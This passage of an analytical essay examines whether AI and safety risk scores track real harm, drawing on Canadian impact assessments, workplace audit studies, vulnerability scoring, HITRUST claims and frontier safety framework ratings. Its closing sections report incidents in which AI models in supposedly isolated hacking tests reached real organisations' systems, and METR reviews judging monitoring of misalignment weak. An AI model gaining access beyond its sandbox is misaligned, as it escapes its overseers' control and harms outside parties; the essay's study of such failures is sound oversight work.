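The government's own staff have identified other weaknesses. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five published assessments since the directive took effect in April 2019. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and to the rules covering only systems developed or bought after April 2020. Some departments had published their assessments after launching their systems, and the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. Because project leads complete the assessments, Bitar and colleagues argued that the public would benefit if outside experts checked how the leads describe their systems.

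During a consultation on that review, participants asked for better assessments, more consistent answers and stronger oversight. In the Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), officials promised line-by-line guidance for the questionnaire. The 2023 directive required departments to publish the assessment and either the expert review or a summary of it before launching a system.

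In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye reports that departments had published 22 assessments by 2024, nearly half of them for systems at IRCC. Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the tool, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. Early ones often came from IT staff, who might know little about law or human rights. Deshaies said that departments did better when they worked with the Secretariat's team, which was optional.

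The 2024 review proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the rules. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have required reviewers to examine the assessment as well as the system. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments made senior officials more accountable and added more detailed questions. The tool now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in 2024.

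### The case for the design

Teams answer the tool's questions about risk early, when they can still change the design easily. A team that learns its hiring screener is at Level III can plan for a person to make the final decision before it builds anything. A finished scoring report might come too late to plan for this.

The small reduction also limits how much a department can gain from paperwork, because mitigation points can lower a system by only one level. Under HITRUST's average, good documents can make up for missing controls across the whole score. A department needs a broad set of safeguards to reach Canada's 80% threshold, so it cannot reduce its duties by adding one or two policies to an otherwise weak programme. A sliding reduction would avoid the jump between 61 and 62 points, but it would also give credit for every small addition.

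Like the Cloud Security Alliance's tiers, the levels sensibly base duties on a system's risk. The duties that apply at every level provide some protection if the score is wrong.

The tool's greatest strength may be that its assessments are published. Kaye spoke to Will Tao, an immigration lawyer whose clients go through IRCC's automated systems. The assessments are his main public source of information about those systems. Alongside one assessment, IRCC published an analysis of how a system for sorting work-permit applications affected different groups. The analysis helped Tao and other lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. Tao had criticised the assessment process but welcomed this disclosure, which gave the lawyers details that a score could not.

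## Whether higher scores go with less harm

Canada's published assessments show how departments scored their systems, but not whether systems with better scores later did less harm. Answering that requires comparing scores with the harm that followed. Researchers have done this for factories, mines and hospitals, but hardly at all for AI.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A score is reliable if two assessors give the same system similar scores, or if one assessor does so on two occasions. To measure this, a company needs at least two people to score the same systems from the same evidence without seeing each other's answers. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale with their software-file scheme.

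A small disagreement between assessors can erase the difference between two close composite scores. If a second assessor gave System A, the customer-service agent, 30 for control effectiveness instead of 40, its composite score would fall from 68 to 65, the same as System B's.

A score has predictive validity if systems with better scores later cause fewer or milder harms. To test this, an analyst needs each system's score on a fixed date and a record of later harm for all the systems, including those with good scores. The analyst also needs a measure of use, such as the number of decisions each system makes, because a heavily used system has more chances to fail.

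A reliable score may still fail to predict harm, because two assessors who read the same policy can agree perfectly about a safeguard that doesn't work. Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict harm, because part of the score is noise. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7.

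### The evidence for AI

No published study appears to have tested whether AI systems with better control or governance scores go on to cause less harm. The closest evidence is a survey by Infosys, an IT services company that sells AI work to businesses. According to CIO Dive, it covered 1,500 senior executives, 95% of whom had experienced at least one "problematic incident" with AI. Only 2% of their companies met the full standards of Infosys's own benchmark for responsible AI. Infosys says that such companies can expect 39% lower financial losses and 18% less severe incidents.

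If each executive represented one company, that 2% is about 30 companies. The same survey supplied both the governance ratings and the incident reports, so it can't show that good governance came first. In Infosys' *Responsible AI Radar infographic*, the 39% is a reduction in incident costs per AI initiative. A company with 39% lower costs per initiative but twice as many initiatives would lose 22% more in total.

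A better study would need incident records, which are growing in number. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three public databases and identifies 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. It compares these incidents with the risks that the responsible organisations had disclosed. Researchers could compare incidents with control scores in a similar way if companies published the scores, but most keep them private.

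Even with the scores, incident counts would be hard to interpret. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how many systems are in use and how often people report incidents. If 3,000 high-scoring systems produced 30 reported incidents and 500 low-scoring systems produced 10, the high-scoring group would have three times as many reported incidents but half the rate per system (1% against 2%).

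Careful companies may also report more of their incidents than careless ones. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats its records from the AI Incident Database as only a sample of publicly visible failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define and categorise incidents differently, which makes the incidents hard to compare.

Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose 1% of low-scoring systems and 0.5% of high-scoring ones cause serious harm each year. A researcher would have to follow about 4,700 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with 200 systems would see one or two such incidents a year, far too few to test its own scores.

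### Five-star audits in South Africa

Workplace safety has much longer records. South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) audits companies' safety management and awards up to five stars. In the late 1990s, its auditors gave companies points for about 300 items, such as whether staff stacked goods safely, and calculated the percentage of points they earned. Five stars required at least 91% and no more than about one lost-time injury a year per 100 workers.

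In *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety management systems and serious injury*, Hedlund (2014) compared these ratings with deaths and permanently disabling injuries. Companies can more easily leave a sprained wrist unreported than a death or a lost limb. Hedlund surveyed 399 manufacturers by post that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, and 234 gave usable replies.

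| Rating | Deaths per 10,000 workers a year | Permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 workers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR, an elite award above five stars | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

The companies had 107 disabling injuries, compared with 419 expected at the national rate. They had 29 deaths, compared with about 38 expected, a difference that could more easily be due to chance than the gap in injuries. Hedlund concludes that the stars are a "sound although imperfect predictor" of injuries.

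That seems a little generous. Companies with four or more stars clearly had fewer disabling injuries than those with three or fewer, but within the higher group, a better rating didn't reliably go with less harm. Four-star companies had fewer disabling injuries than five-star ones, and more deaths than companies with three stars or fewer. NOSCAR companies had no deaths partly because a company with a fatal injury could not enter the contest for the award.

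The stars also depended partly on injuries, since a company with many lost-time injuries couldn't get five stars however good its audit. Some link with serious injuries was therefore likely even if the audit points had no relation to safety. Hedlund compared stars and injuries from the same three years, so the link between them doesn't show that the stars predicted later injuries.

Companies could also choose when to face an audit. Hedlund describes a safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths fell outside the auditors' 365-day window. In the survey, 72% of respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive issue from an auditor. Companies that thought they could had worse attitudes to safety, but their star ratings were not significantly lower.

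### Who answers the questions

A Government of Ontario study of mines compared survey answers with medical-aid cases, which are injuries that need professional treatment. The questions concerned the province's Internal Responsibility System, under which everyone from miner to chief executive shares responsibility for safety. The researchers grouped the questions by theme and checked whether mines that scored well on each theme had fewer injuries. For six themes, the study's synopsis also gives the number of questions put to workers:

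| Theme | Questions | Put to workers | Match with injury record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 8 | 3 (38%) | Good |
| Safety information | 6 | 1 (17%) | Reasonable |
| Initiatives and responses | 26 | 3 (12%) | None |
| Demonstrating leadership | 39 | 2 (5%) | None |
| Issues within the responsibility system | 45 | 2 (4%) | None |
| Accountability | 8 | 0 | None |

The match was better where workers answered more of the questions. The researchers suggest that workers can see whether managers put policies into practice, while senior staff usually know the "correct" answers and want to look good. Managers therefore gave much the same answers at safe mines as at dangerous ones.

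One exception to the pattern was a set of four questions about responsibility between workers and their direct supervisors. The answers didn't match the injury record at all, though four questions may have been too few to measure this well. The synopsis also describes the matches only in words, so it is unclear how strong the good ones were. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to AI questionnaires that project leads complete, such as Canada's. A recruiter who uses System B, the hiring screener, every day may know better than the manager who wrote the review procedure whether anyone reviews the system's rejections.

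### When nearly everyone scores well

Scores from outside auditors can also fall close together. NOSA borrowed heavily from the International Safety Rating, an American audit scheme that many mines used in the 1980s. According to Hedlund's review, Eisner and Leger found in 1988 that South African mines' stars under that scheme did not correlate with their accident rates. In 1991 Guastello found "no discernible effect on accident rates" in data from South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American industry, but later retracted the significance tests.

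Hedlund objects that most of the mines in Eisner and Leger's study already had four or five stars, so the researchers could easily have missed a real link between ratings and accidents. This is a sound defense of the audits, which may have made all the mines safer. But the stars are still of little use for choosing the safer mine, because nearly every mine gets a high rating.

Eisner and Leger also noticed that reported injuries at top-rated mines had fallen while deaths had not. They suspected that the scheme encouraged mines to report fewer injuries. A public inquiry in 1995 found no basis for encouraging mines to adopt such systems, partly because highly rated mines had continued to have very large disasters.

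### Certification and injuries

The best evidence that an audit scheme reduces harm comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO's standard for managing AI, it required companies to have certain processes rather than achieve a particular injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

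Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose injuries fell from 50 to 45 at the uncertified workplaces and from 50 to 36 at the certified ones. Without certification, injuries at the certified workplaces would probably also have fallen to 45, so certification cut them by 9, or 20%. They estimated a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

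They also found that certification attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Both effects make a certified supplier more likely to be safe, so a buyer can benefit from both. A company deciding whether to seek certification should count only the 20%, because certification didn't cause the earlier difference.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification in a sample of 211 US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and a fault in one step could quickly affect the next. That may be encouraging for companies whose AI agents depend on one another. But at six companies in Iran, three of them certified, injuries were no lower in the certified years, although such a small sample could easily miss a 20% drop.

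These studies compare certified companies with uncertified ones, so they support using a well-designed pass mark, but they don't show that a company scoring 90 is safer than one scoring 80.

### Security tools and hospital breaches

The hospital evidence is less favourable, and it concerns something very close to control implementation. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) counted how many of about ten security technologies, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, each US hospital used. They compared the counts with data breaches at more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013.

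The researchers expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. In the first year of their model, each additional technology went with about 40% higher odds of a breach. The results barely changed when they tested different time lags to check whether breaches had prompted hospitals to buy more security. They suggest that hospitals with impressive security may attract hackers, or may have more data worth stealing.

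The study's counting method may explain part of the result. The researchers counted a breach in one part of a hospital group as a breach at every hospital in the group, on the grounds that the hospitals often share patient records. The 938 breaches in the study therefore include some events counted more than once. If large groups also tend to buy more technology, this method would make technology look more dangerous than it is.

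Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two classes by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In one class the risk levelled off after 2006, while in the other it kept rising. The researchers interpret the first class as "substantive" adopters, which built security into their daily work, and the second as "symbolic" adopters, which bought it mainly for appearances. Small, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the second class.

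The researchers didn't observe how any hospital used its technology, so this interpretation is unconfirmed. The model formed the classes from the breach records, so it is unsurprising that one class had more breaches. There is firmer evidence that a count of installed safeguards didn't identify the hospitals with fewer breaches. If the same is true of AI, System A's score of 95 for implementation is weak evidence of safety.

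### Scores for software flaws

Security researchers have tested whether vulnerability scores are reliable and whether they predict outcomes. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws, to rate four flaws each. Raters had to judge whether an attack could affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws where the researchers analysed this question, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other. Agreement between raters was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

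Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. In 51 of the 118 new ratings, they put the flaw in a different severity band, and 68% of them changed at least one rating. Wunder and colleagues had chosen questions that experts argue about, so everyday ratings are probably more consistent. More experience with CVSS didn't improve accuracy, but consulting the official documentation while rating did. About 30% of participants had never read it.

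Scoring systems also disagree with each other. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. CVSS and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), for instance, measure different things, so this disagreement isn't quite a failure of reliability.

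In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) properly tested whether scores predict attacks. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication. They then selected the top 5% under each scoring system and checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue of known attacks over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later in CISA's catalogue | In CVSS's top 5% | In EPSS's top 5% | Expected from a random 5% |
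|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025, which is expected because CVSS isn't meant to predict attacks. Its lead disappeared in early 2026, but that period had only 11 cases, so one or two flaws could change the order. Both systems missed more than half of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

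Ties made the CVSS results partly arbitrary. So many flaws scored 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule, which put older flaws first, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Breaking the ties differently could have put between 3 and 9 of the 40 on that list.

This test was possible because the scores, their dates and the later attacks are all public, but not every security score has been tested this way. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a proposed composite score that combines CVSS, EPSS, evidence of known attacks and importance to the business. That score has not yet been tested on a large scale.

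### HITRUST's 99.62%

HITRUST, whose AI certification averages scores for policies, procedures and controls, makes an unusually direct claim about outcomes. According to its *2026 Trust Report*, 99.62% of the environments it had certified reported no security breach in 2025. The report contrasts this with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of organisations had experienced a breach, and calls HITRUST's results "statistically proven outcomes".

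The two figures measure different things:

| | HITRUST's figure | The surveys, as HITRUST describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One certified environment | A whole company |
| Event | A breach of that environment | A breach, or in the UK survey a "breach or attack" |
| Period | 2025 | The previous 12 months in the UK survey, no fixed period in the others |
| Who is included | Environments that passed an assessment | Companies in general, or only very large ones in KPMG's survey |

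An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be a small part of a company. Suppose a company has 20 separate environments, each with a 2.5% chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one is breached that year is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Yet the company could truthfully report that 97.5% of its environments are breach-free in a typical year.

The difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At HITRUST's rate of 0.38%, a company would need about 134 environments to have a 40% chance of a breach. The gap is also wider because the UK figure can include failed attacks, and because more companies will report ever having had a breach than having had one in a single year.

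Companies that pay for an assessment and pass it were probably more careful than average to begin with, as Viswanathan and colleagues found for OHSAS 18001. They used matched workplaces and earlier injury records to separate this selection effect from the benefit of certification. HITRUST's comparison uses neither method, so it can't show how much of the low breach rate is due to certification.

HITRUST makes a serious effort to find breaches. Its contracts require customers to report any breach of a certified environment, and it searches public sources for cases they haven't reported. More than two-thirds of its customers hold its fullest certificate, which also requires an outside assessor to ask after a year whether there have been any breaches. But a customer that reports a breach may put its certificate at risk, and no one can report a breach they haven't noticed.

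HITRUST also checked the 50 largest US healthcare breaches of 2025 and found none in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how many healthcare environments are certified. If 1% are, and they are no safer than the rest, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 breaches would be in a certified environment. If 10% are, the chance is only 0.5%, and the result would be good evidence that certified environments are safer.

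The breach figures compare certified environments with other organisations, so they don't show whether a certified company with a score of 90 has fewer breaches than one that barely reached the pass mark of 62. HITRUST could find out, because it holds both the scores and the breach reports. This would take a long time, though, since 1,000 environments would produce only about four breaches a year at the 2025 rate. Scores for its entry-level certificate would help little, because they average 99.57 out of 100.

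These figures don't cover most of the harm an AI system can do. For example, a hiring screener could wrongly reject thousands of people even if the environment it runs in has never had a breach.

### What carries over to AI

There is better evidence for pass marks than for fine distinctions between scores. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries than similar uncertified ones, and South African companies with at least four stars had fewer disabling injuries than companies with lower ratings. But no study here shows that a few extra points near the top go with less harm. On this evidence, a company has little reason to treat System A, which scored 68, as safer than System B, which scored 65.

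The source of the evidence also seems to matter. Counts of installed technology did badly in the hospitals, while workers' answers did fairly well in the mines. Physical tests have a good record too. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports that cars with better crash-test ratings clearly tended to have lower driver death rates, although the order didn't always hold for the middle ratings. This supports giving more credit for testing an AI system's safeguards by attacking them than for documenting them.

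But an AI system can change overnight when a supplier updates the model behind it, whereas a car of a given model keeps the same frame after the crash test and a factory usually keeps the same machines from March to December. If the supplier updates the model every two months and the company scores the system once a year, the score applies to the model in use for only two of the twelve months. A company should record the model version with every score and every incident, and repeat at least its tests of effectiveness after each update.

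Frequent updates leave too little time to compare scores with rare disasters, but they may leave enough to compare scores with common errors. If System A handles 10,000 refund requests a month, staff could check a large random sample of its decisions. If they checked all 10,000, they could distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1.5% within a month. For System B, recruiters could reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the screener's scores. Over several updates, the company could see whether higher effectiveness scores went with fewer errors.

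Common errors may still be a poor guide to the worst ones. The NOSA companies had 74% fewer disabling injuries than expected from the national rate, but only 23% fewer deaths. Similarly, System A's mistaken refunds could fall sharply while its risk of a large theft falls much less.

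## Whether the scores measure only paperwork

The weak evidence that scores track harm invites a harsher criticism, which is that they measure only paperwork. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the inputs to a composite score are documents or an organisation's own reports.
2. Documents and reports can be complete while a control fails.
3. When that happens, the score stays the same.
4. The score therefore measures the documents, not the safety of the system.

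The first three steps hold for many of the schemes described so far, but the conclusion claims more than they support.

### Scores for written commitments

Several of these schemes rely mainly on documents and self-reports. Canada's questionnaire, HITRUST's fuller AI assessment and even Huang and colleagues' scheme for scoring software files all give credit for what organisations have written. OWASP's rules for AIVSS are stricter about evidence that safeguards work.

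Ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks rely only on documents. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these policies for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

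A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it. Otherwise it scores 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, depending on how thorough the commitment is. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, and gave each of four dimensions a quarter of the total.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
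|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | **20%** |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | **18%** |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would rank first. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

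Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages may underrate a company with careful practices and a short policy, and overrate one that writes detailed promises and breaks them. The percentages also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising outside audits and then hiring poor auditors.

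The choice of evidence affects the ranking. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly. AI Lab Watch, which also uses evidence beyond the frameworks, scores Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

Written commitments are still useful because outsiders can check whether a company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

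Under California's SB 53, large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to keep their commitments, but also to write vague ones, so it makes sense for the rating to penalise vague language.

### From activity to lower risk

A policy reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to separate having a policy from acting on it in a stress test of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Instead of using real managers, they had an AI model, GPT-5.5, play four people at a consumer lender: a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system.

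In each role, the model applied the framework to either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for underwriters, the staff who decide on applications. It also faced one of three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who relied too heavily on the system. The researchers collected five answers for each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem, 120 in total, and a language model then scored them in a separate step.

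| What the answer did | Answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Applied the framework sensibly from its role and identified who was responsible for what | 120 |
| Produced governance value, for example by getting the problem to someone who could act on it | 57 |
| Plausibly reduced the likelihood or impact of harm | 22 |

A scheme that rewarded activity would have given full marks to all 120 answers, including the 98 that earned no clear "yes" for reducing risk.

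All 30 of the senior executive's answers produced governance value, but only 3 of the system owner's 30 did. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the gap to a difference in authority. The owner may be the first to notice that underwriters have stopped thinking for themselves, but may have no power to pause the system.

Answers about the loan model and the assistant produced governance value at similar rates, but 17 of 60 answers about the loan model plausibly reduced risk, compared with only 5 of 60 about the assistant. None of the 20 answers about underwriters relying too heavily on the assistant plausibly reduced risk. The loan model has scores and thresholds that a manager can adjust. Much of the assistant's risk comes from how people use it, which a review of the model alone would miss.

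These figures come from written answers, so the 22 are believable descriptions of risk reduction, not actual reductions. GPT-5.5 may also have given executives more influence than they would have in a real bank. The researchers call their scoring diagnostic rather than validated and want to repeat the test with people.

Their distinction is more useful than their percentages. They recommend that guidance connect each activity to the decision it improves, the person authorized to make it, and the corrections available. For System B, the hiring screener, the company could ask who receives the monthly bias report and whether that person can stop the screener. If nobody can, the report deserves little credit for effectiveness.

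### How audits drift towards documents

Workplace safety auditors had this problem long before AI. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) examines safety audits in South Australia, where organisations use them as evidence that they control their risks. The problems Blewett and O'Keeffe describe include paperwork that people produce just for the audit, and goal displacement, in which an organisation pursues the audit score instead of safety. They also criticise audits that leave workers out, which fits the results from Ontario's mines.

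Audits drift toward paperwork because it is easier to check than practice. An auditor with two days on site can read a procedure in an hour, but may need a week to see whether the night shift follows it. A missing signature is also an easier finding to defend than an opinion that the procedure is dangerous. The company can then add the signature and raise its score at the next audit without making the procedure any safer.

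An auditor of System B would face the same temptation, because it takes only minutes to check that the company has a procedure for reviewing rejected applicants. To find out whether recruiters follow it, the auditor would have to reread applications, perhaps with help from someone who knows the job.

Favourable audits have preceded serious industrial accidents. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins writes in *Lessons from Longford* (2000) that a team from Esso's parent company had audited Esso's safety management system about six months earlier and reported favourably. Esso had planned a hazard study of the part of the plant that exploded, but had never carried it out.

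BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in March 2005, killing 15 people. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's five US refineries and reported in 2007. It found that BP's audits had focused mainly on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to have used the audits to check whether those systems made the refineries as safe as it wanted.

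These cases support the second step of the paperwork argument, since plants with serious hazards had received good audit results. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators look closely at old audits after an explosion but not when a plant keeps running safely.

### A filter that silently stops working

A thought experiment can test the third step of the argument, that the score stays the same. On 1 January the retailer scores System A, its customer-service agent, at 68. On 1 March the supplier updates the underlying model, and the new version labels refund requests differently. The fraud filter still runs on every request but no longer recognises any of them as refunds, so it blocks nothing, and no alarm sounds. The question is whether any component of the score would change and, if so, when.

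| Component | Score on 1 January | Evidence | When the score would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 95 | A record that the filter is on | Never, because it is still on |
| Effectiveness | 40 | Test attacks | At the next test |
| Exposure, reversed | 50 | What the agent can do, and where | Never, because its powers and customers are the same |
| Compliance | 100 | A notice that customers are talking to an AI | Never, because the notice is still there |

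Only the effectiveness rating can change, and only if the assessor tests the filter. If the company tests once a year, the composite score stays at 68 for ten months and then drops to 56, assuming the filter was the only working safeguard. With monthly tests, the score drops within a month. If the assessor rates effectiveness from the written policy, the score stays at 68 until someone notices that money is missing.

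The monthly test could use only 20 attacks. A filter that normally stops 40% of attacks would block about 8 of them. The chance that it would block none by bad luck is about 1 in 27,000, so a result of zero would be conclusive evidence that the filter was not working normally.

A partial failure is harder to catch. If the filter's success rate fell from 40% to 20%, and the team investigated after any month in which the filter blocked four attacks or fewer, it would have only a 63% chance of noticing the failure in a given month. If the success rate stayed at 40%, the team would still investigate about once every 20 months.

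The retailer could find a complete failure of the filter even sooner by sending the agent one obviously fraudulent request every morning. If the filter lets the request through, someone should investigate that day. This test would cost almost nothing, and it suggests a way to judge any other evidence, which is to ask whether it would look different if the control had stopped working. A policy would look the same, and a configuration record would change only if someone had switched the filter off, but the daily test result would change by the next morning.

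Controls sometimes fail unnoticed, even at companies that study their systems closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company tested its models' hacking skills in simulations meant to have no internet access. A misconfiguration connected the simulations to the internet, and in four incidents the models gained access to real organisations' systems.

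Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. A score that gave credit for isolating the tests would have been wrong for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

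In another case, a gap in the coverage of automated filters lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company then revised its rating for risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so the rating had not accounted for the gap during those eleven months.

The January incident also shows why records matter. Anthropic's staff came across it while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Without stored transcripts, they would have had nothing to search. Transcripts are paperwork too, but unlike policies, which state what people intend, they record what a system did.

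So the third step is true of many scores between tests. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a score that misses a particular failure can still be evidence about safety in general. OHSAS 18001 certification, for example, was based on processes but still reduced injuries. A company that keeps its procedures up to date may also be quicker to notice a broken filter. System A's score of 68 could therefore be weak evidence that its owner is careful without being any evidence that the filter is working today.

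### What outside assessors can find

Many companies answer the argument that scores measure only paperwork by hiring an outside assessor. An outsider can correct a bad self-assessment, as happened with the US defence contractor MORSECORP. Its contracts with the Army and Air Force required it to implement every security control in the NIST standard SP 800-171. Contractors score themselves by starting at 110 and subtracting 1, 3 or 5 points for each missing control, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203.

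The US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out what the company admitted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells it that the score is actually −142 |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score |

MORSECORP reported a score of 104, equivalent to 98 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a consultant's figure was equivalent to 19. The reported score was not even a good measure of paperwork, because for the three years before reporting it, MORSECORP had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, although its contracts required one.

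MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system for eleven months after the consultant found the error. The case began with a whistleblower, whom Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies as Kevin Berich, the company's head of security. The company settled in 2025 for $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement over a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one.

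One prosecuted case can't show how many contractors inflate their scores, but it suggests that assessors should send their results to whoever relies on the score as well as to the company that pays them. A retailer that relied on a vendor's score when buying an AI agent would want to know promptly if that score was corrected from 98 to 19, and the vendor might delay telling it.

An outside assessor may also see little more than documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The report makes separate claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely hidden misalignment is and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. It combines these claims into an overall judgement that the risk is low.

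In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

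That difference matters a great deal for the next model. ARIA's formula, which multiplies inherent risk by one minus the control rating, makes a convenient illustration (the numbers are invented):

| | Inherent risk | Control rating | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, weak safeguards | 20 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Strong model, strong safeguards | 90 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Next model, same weak safeguards | 80 | 0.1 | 72 |

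The first two models have the same residual risk, and ARIA would approve both. But the first company is safe only until it trains a more capable model, when its residual risk would rise from 18 to 72 without any safeguard getting worse. A reader who sees only "18" or "low" has no warning of this.

The October review relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it made no redactions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

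METR has since had much better access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Here too, a single label would have hidden that possibility from managers, who needed to know about it because a warning threshold is useful only if people notice when a model crosses it.

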